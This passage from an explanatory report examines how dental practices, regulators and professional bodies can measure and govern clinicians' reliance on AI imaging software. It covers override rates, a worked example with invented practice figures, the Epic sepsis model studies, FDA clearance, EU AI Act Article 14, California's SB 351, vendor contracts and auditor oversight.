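The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, because the software can log every rejected mark, but it is also easy to misread. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or that the tool is accurate and the cases are simple. A high rate may come from careful checking or from clinicians dismissing alerts they're tired of seeing.

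The override rate has a bigger gap in dentistry, because it counts only what dentists do with the software's marks. If the software and the dentist both miss decay, there is no mark to override. The rate also leaves out cases where a dentist spots decay but removes it from the chart because the software didn't mark the tooth. A manager who set a target for overrides would make things worse, since dentists could meet it by rejecting a few marks at random.

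### One month in an invented practice

The figures in this example are invented. The imagined four-dentist practice now records first readings. In one month, its dentists read X-rays for 300 patients with the software on and for another 30 with it off.

In their first readings of the 300 patients, the dentists reported decay on 240 surfaces, and the software marked 260. They agreed on 170, leaving 90 surfaces that only the software had marked and 70 that only a dentist had reported. The dentists made their final decisions after seeing the marks. An outside dentist, who saw neither the marks nor anyone's answers, then judged the 160 disputed surfaces.

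| Disputed surfaces | Number | Decayed | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software marked it, dentist accepted the mark | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| Only the software marked it, dentist rejected the mark | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Only the dentist found it, dentist kept the finding | 42 | 34 | 8 |
| Only the dentist found it, dentist dropped the finding | 28 | 18 | 10 |

The dentists rejected 36 of 260 marks, an override rate of 14%. They were right about 30 of the 36. A manager who looked only at these numbers would probably conclude that the dentists were checking the software well.

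The rest of the table is less encouraging. On 106 surfaces (24 + 30 + 34 + 18), the dentists were right at first and the software was wrong. The dentists gave up the right answer on 42 of these, accepting 24 false marks and dropping 18 real lesions, an over-reliance rate of 40%. On the other 54 surfaces, the software was right, and the dentists failed to follow it on 14, an under-reliance rate of 26%.

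Altogether, the software led them to correct 40 wrong answers and change 42 right ones to wrong, so their final readings on the disputed surfaces were slightly less accurate than their first ones. If 50 of the 54 accepted marks had been real decay, the software would have helped them greatly, and the override rate would still have been 14%.

For the 30 patients seen with the software off, the outside dentist read all of the X-rays in full and found 32 decayed surfaces. The practice's dentists had found 21 of them, or 66%. The software, run at the end of the day, marked 20. The dentists and the software had both missed seven surfaces, which no record of overrides or disagreements would have revealed.

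One month is too short to show whether skills are declining. With only 32 lesions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. A year of similar months would give the practice 384 lesions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points and notice a large fall from one year to the next, but not a small one.

The four dentists also each read five test images. They rejected the software's false mark in 8 of 10 readings but found the lesion it had missed in only 4 of the other 10. These numbers are also small, but together with the 18 dropped lesions they suggest that these dentists trust the software too much when it marks nothing. The practice could require dentists to re-examine the tooth before removing a finding from their first reading, and ask them to look in the mouth before accepting a mark for something they hadn't spotted themselves.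 It could then check next month whether the figures improve.

### What the measuring costs

The times below are invented too, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Task | Assumption | Time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Recording first readings | 300 patients, 30 seconds each | 2 h 30 min |
| Slower appointments with the software off | 30 patients, 3 minutes each | 1 h 30 min |
| Test images | 20 readings, 2 minutes each | 40 min |
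| Outside dentist judges disputed surfaces | 160 surfaces, 1 minute each | 2 h 40 min |
| Outside dentist reads X-rays in full | 30 patients, 4 minutes each | 2 h |
| Putting the figures together | | 1 h |
| Meeting to discuss them | 4 dentists, 30 minutes each | 2 h |
| Total | | 12 h 20 min |

If each dentist sees patients for 130 hours a month, this takes about 2.4% of the practice's clinical time. More than a third of that is the outside dentist's work, which the practice would have to pay for or trade with a neighbouring practice. The practice would also lose income from the slower appointments. Given these costs, the owner of a small business might reasonably ask whether software that needs this much checking is worth having.

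A less time-consuming version would still be useful. The outside dentist could judge a random quarter of the disputed surfaces, which would save two hours, and the practice could hold its software-off sessions every second month. A dentist working alone with 75 patients a month would need less than 40 minutes to record first readings. If a practice has time for only one of the five measures, it should probably choose recording first readings. An outside dentist can judge an old X-ray at any time, but nobody can recover a treating dentist's unaided reading once that dentist has seen the software's marks.

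## What can regulators and professional bodies require?

A practice that records first readings can learn how its dentists use the software. Telling whether the software itself has got worse is much harder, because one practice sees too few cases.

Suppose an update raises the share of decayed teeth that a program misses from 25% to 35%. A dentist who can check the program's results on 40 teeth known to be decayed each year would expect 10 misses before the update and 14 after it. But even without the update, chance would produce 14 or more misses in about one year in ten, so the dentist has little reason to suspect the software. If 100 such dentists pooled their results, they would expect the yearly total to rise from 1,000 misses to 1,400, which chance could hardly explain. Regulators, professional bodies and large buyers can sometimes make practices share their records and make vendors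 reveal what they changed, which an individual dentist can't do.

### The Epic sepsis model

The hospital sepsis tool that scored 0.63 in an outside test was the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released it in 2018. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

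*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors learned little from many of the correct alerts, because only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff got about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

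Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a tool performs across a population. A doctor at Michigan would have noticed many false alarms, but even good sepsis software produces many. The missed patients were harder to notice, since a doctor who recognised sepsis without an alert would just treat it.

Epic had reported better figures, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not say Epic's analysis was wrong. A hospital that read only the company's summary might not have known to ask how Epic defined sepsis.

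### What changed afterwards

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. It beat the first version at all four health systems, but its results differed a great deal between them.

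| Health system | Score at which the model finds 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than Emory does. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. If we count those patients as missed, the model found about 42% of all cases at Michigan instead of 60%, although there would have been little time for the model to make a difference for them.

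The study didn't test whether the second version saves lives. It also came late. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version, but nobody had published an independent test of it across several health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan results, so publishing a tool's failure evidently isn't enough to end its use.

Other Epic models besides its sepsis model have done worse outside the company's own tests. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which three of Epic's models scored below the ranges the company had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate tools locally.

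### Independent testing

External validation means testing a tool on patients whose data weren't used to build it, preferably in a test run by people who don't work for the developer. In October 2024, the ADA opened a document on external validation for comment, which the Texas Dental Association listed as *ADA technical report calls for external validation of AI algorithms in dentistry* (2024). A technical report is advisory, so it can't require vendors to submit to a test or dentists to ask for the results, but a large dental group or an insurer could refuse to buy products that hadn't passed one.

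The sepsis results suggest that dentistry needs two kinds of test. A national test could show whether a product works at all, and a local one could show whether its threshold suits a practice's patients. A small practice can't run the national test and would struggle to run the local one. Even the imagined four-dentist practice would need about a year of checks to measure a detection rate with much precision. The ADA told the US health department in February 2026 that rural practices face high upfront costs and gaps in staff readiness for AI, according to TDMR's *ADA responds to HHS request for information on AI adoption in dentistry*.

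A professional body could do much of this work once for everyone. It could collect old X-rays from ordinary practices, select those whose correct reading is now known, and run every new version of each product on them. It would have to keep the images secret, or vendors could train their software on them. It could also publish results separately for children, older patients and different X-ray sensors, so that a practice could look up the results for patients most like its own.

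### Device clearance

Vendors can't legally sell a dental imaging tool in the United States without the FDA's permission. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. Most dental tools go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved a plan for them in advance.

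This rule is binding, and the FDA can enforce it by keeping a product off the market or seeking its removal. The FDA also publishes summaries like the one that revealed Overjet's blind spot for overlapping teeth. But the manufacturer usually supplies the evidence, and the FDA doesn't regulate how dentists practise, so clearance can't ensure that a dentist looks at the X-ray first or that a practice checks whether the default threshold suits its patients.

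### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight goes further, because it covers the relationship between the tool and its user. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 14, the company that makes a high-risk system must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the user to carry out, or both. These measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employed dentist who isn't allowed to overrule the software seems to lack that authority.

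Article 14 is weaker on automation bias. The maker has to enable users to stay aware of it, but awareness doesn't give a dentist with 15 minutes per patient more time to check the AI's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a law paper, argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for medical images.

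The start date is also a problem. The duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, but a product already on sale by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private dentist could keep using a program launched in 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it. Critics quoted in Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) warned that this gives companies a reason to rush products onto the market. The exemption could also discourage a vendor from redesigning a poor display, because a significant redesign would bring the product under the rules.

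Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that in December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to set specific rules later. Lawmakers rejected the idea in the May 2026 deal that postponed the dates. But on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed a similar change as part of a reform of device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee's proposals, which are not yet law, would remove requirements that appear in both laws, have the Commission propose AI rules tailored to devices, and give health institutions rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

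Device makers reasonably complain about having to comply with two overlapping laws. MedTech Europe, their trade association, sees the reform as the way to settle concerns that the May deal left open. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that safeguards would then depend on future rules, with no guarantee of when those rules would arrive or what they would cover. The concern about timing seems justified, since hospitals and practices already use these tools. A single set of rules could protect patients just as well, as long as the old duties stayed in force until the new ones were ready.

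One part of the Act already requires European dental practices to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though after this year's amendments they needn't guarantee any particular level.

### Who may direct a dentist's decisions

None of these rules would stop a manager from asking a dentist why a tooth the AI marked has no filling. Rules on who may own or direct a practice come closer to preventing this.

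In Britain, a company commits an offence if it carries on the business of dentistry while most of its directors are not registered dentists or dental care professionals. This rule ensures that the board includes people with something to lose professionally, but they can still set sales targets.

Many US states allow only dentists to own dental practices, but dental service organisations work around this by owning only the business side. California's SB 351, in force since January 2026, forbids private equity groups and hedge funds involved with a dental practice from interfering with dentists' professional judgement, including which diagnostic tests are appropriate and how many patients a dentist sees in a given time. They also may not control billing decisions or approve the choice of equipment. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations.

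This law covers scheduling as well as diagnosis, so it addresses some of the pressure that leads clinicians to passively cede control. But it doesn't apply to a practice owned by a dentist who pushes colleagues to follow the marks, or to a vendor whose default settings have much the same effect. It is unclear whether imaging software counts as equipment, or when a manager's monthly question about untreated findings becomes interference. No court would test these points unless a dentist was willing to complain about an employer.

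Ownership rules can also protect dentists from competition, as North Carolina's dental board tried to do with teeth whitening. A rule that protects particular decisions is easier to justify than one that just reserves the profits for dentists.

### What to put in the contract

A practice can secure some of these rights without waiting for lawmakers. The consultation draft from Ontario's dental regulator, the RCDSO, suggests questions to ask a vendor before adopting a tool, including how the company monitors performance, issues updates and handles errors. Answering these questions doesn't commit the vendor to anything, so the practice will need some of the answers written into the contract.

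The most useful clause would let the practice change how the tool works. The practice should be able to hide the tool's marks until a dentist has recorded a reading, turn off types of finding, and adjust the threshold if the product's clearance allows it. The clause should also prevent updates from restoring the defaults without notice.

The vendor should have to announce updates in advance, describe what has changed, and give error rates for the old and new versions. The practice could then test the new version before using it on patients.

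The contract should let the practice leave at short notice and take its records with it in a format that other software can read. Those records include the dentists' first readings and their reasons for rejecting the AI's marks. If cancelling meant losing them, it would harm the practice even if the subscription was cheap.

A small practice may have to accept the vendor's standard contract terms or go without the tool, and suing the vendor for failing to give notice of an update would rarely be worth the cost. A professional association could help by publishing model clauses and naming vendors that accept them. An employed dentist gets no rights under the contract, because the employer signs it, and so needs a matching promise from the employer, such as permission to hide the marks.

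### Dental regulators in Ontario, Britain and Australia

Dental regulators control dentists' licences, so they have more influence over daily practice than device regulators do. So far they have mostly used that influence to explain how existing duties apply to AI.

The RCDSO's draft is the most practical, though it states that it creates no new professional requirements. It advises dentists to avoid a tool if they can't get enough information to understand its reliability, to keep an audit system that tracks the AI's output and the decisions based on it, and to stop using a tool if its errors warrant it. Dentists should also tell patients beforehand when AI will directly affect their care and, where possible, accommodate those who want little or none of it. The draft recommends critically reviewing all AI output, but doesn't mention reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's output or practising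 without the software.

In August 2025, Britain's GDC published a review by Peninsula Dental School of 45 studies from 12 countries, including 18 from China and 13 from the United States. None came from the UK. The review found little use of AI in real dental services and large gaps in the evidence, including on best practice and large-scale trials.

British researchers have tested dental AI, although the review includes no UK studies. The British ADEPT study of 23 dentists appeared in 2021, within the review's period, so the reviewers must have either missed it or applied criteria that excluded it. The GDC would still struggle to base detailed rules on this evidence. If it required dentists to read every X-ray first, for example, it could not point to a British trial showing that patients benefit. Its general standards apply in the meantime, and a dentist who ignores them can lose their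 registration whether or not software was involved.

In Australia, the Dental Board works with Ahpra, a national agency that regulates many kinds of health practitioners. Their joint guidance on AI applies the professions' existing codes of conduct and, like Ontario's, leaves the practitioner responsible for care. It expects practitioners to understand a tool well enough to use it safely and to apply their own judgement to its output, even if the device regulator has approved the tool. This joint approach gives the same advice to a dentist and a radiologist who use similar imaging software, but general advice can't deal with problems particular to dentistry, such as diagnosing and selling treatment in the same appointment.

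Advice from a regulator can still have consequences, because a dentist who ignored it might find it harder to show that a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. The table separates what is directly enforceable from what isn't.

| Instrument | Status | Who can enforce it, and against whom |
|---|---|---|
| ADA technical report | Advice | Nobody |
| US device clearance | Binding | The FDA, against manufacturers |
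| Article 14 | Binding on new or redesigned devices from August 2028, unless the EU changes it | National authorities, mainly against manufacturers |
| AI guidance in Ontario and Australia | Advice on existing duties | The regulator, if a dentist breaches the underlying duty |
| California's SB 351 | Binding | The attorney general, against private equity groups and hedge funds |
| Purchase contract | Binding | The practice, against the vendor |

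California's SB 1120, which reserves decisions on medical necessity for qualified people, is also binding, but it is not in the table because it applies to health plans. No binding rule in the table requires a practice to measure whether its dentists can still catch the software's errors.

### The ADA's investments

Professional bodies could fill some of these gaps, but dentists must be able to trust them to judge products fairly. The ADA has invested in both Overjet and Pearl, two companies whose software it would be helping dentists assess.

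ADA News' *ADA invests in Pearl* reports that the money comes from the association's reserves and that the association describes its investments as strictly financial and "not an endorsement" of any product. A committee of two ADA trustees and five entrepreneurs, one of them a dentist, recommended the investments. Its chair, Roger Liew, said the ADA wants to support forward-thinking businesses that are rethinking what the industry needs. In the same article, Pearl's chief executive, Ophir Tanz, said the investment "validates AI as a pivotal technology in modern dentistry." A dentist who reads that in the association's own news service could easily take it as an endorsement, at least of the technology.

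The objection to these stakes is that the ADA also advises dentists on AI. It surveys dentists about their use of AI, publishes a guide that describes showing patients the software's marks, and produces technical documents on how to test such products. If a rigorous test found that most dental AI causes unnecessary fillings, the ADA's shares would lose value. Owning stakes in two rivals may make the ADA less likely to favour one over the other, but it also gives the ADA a reason to want the whole market to grow.

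These documents show no sign that the investments have changed the ADA's advice. Its call for external validation could expose weaknesses in products it partly owns, and its survey found that many dentists don't want AI. The investments may also be too small to influence anyone, though the article doesn't give the amounts. Selling the shares would be simpler, but the ADA could also remove much of the remaining doubt by disclosing its holdings in every document about AI, keeping the investment committee out of technical work, and leaving product tests to a body with no shares in the companies.

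### What the auditors' regulator found

Auditors face a similar problem because they sign opinions on company accounts and increasingly use software to pick out suspicious transactions. Their UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), supervises firms as well as individuals. In June 2025 it published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI.

The firms had central processes for testing and approving a tool before their auditors could use it, which is more than the imagined dental practice did. But they did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. They tended to track how often staff used them, for purposes such as managing licences. Usage figures have much the same weakness as a dentist's override rate, because a tool that auditors use every day may be helping them or replacing checks they used to do properly.

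These were some of the best-resourced professional firms in the country, with specialist technology staff and a regulator that can inspect their work and fine them. If they didn't measure the effect of their tools on their own initiative, a dental practice probably won't either. The FRC published guidance on AI alongside the review, including an example of how a firm might use and document a tool. It presented this guidance as help with existing standards, not as new requirements.

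Dental regulators could look at practices as the FRC looks at firms. The GDC registers individual professionals, but in England the Care Quality Commission inspects dental practices, and its regulations already require them to monitor the quality of their services. Its inspectors could ask a practice what it knows about its software's errors and when its dentists last read X-rays without the software.

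A regulator could sensibly begin with large dental groups, which have the most cases to learn from. It could require each group to report a few figures in the same form every year, such as the share of known lesions that the software missed and the share that the group's dentists found with the software off. Groups might try to make their figures look good, so an outside dentist would need to check a sample. The regulator could then compare groups that use the same product. If the share of missed lesions rose in all of them after an update, it could ask the vendor what had changed.
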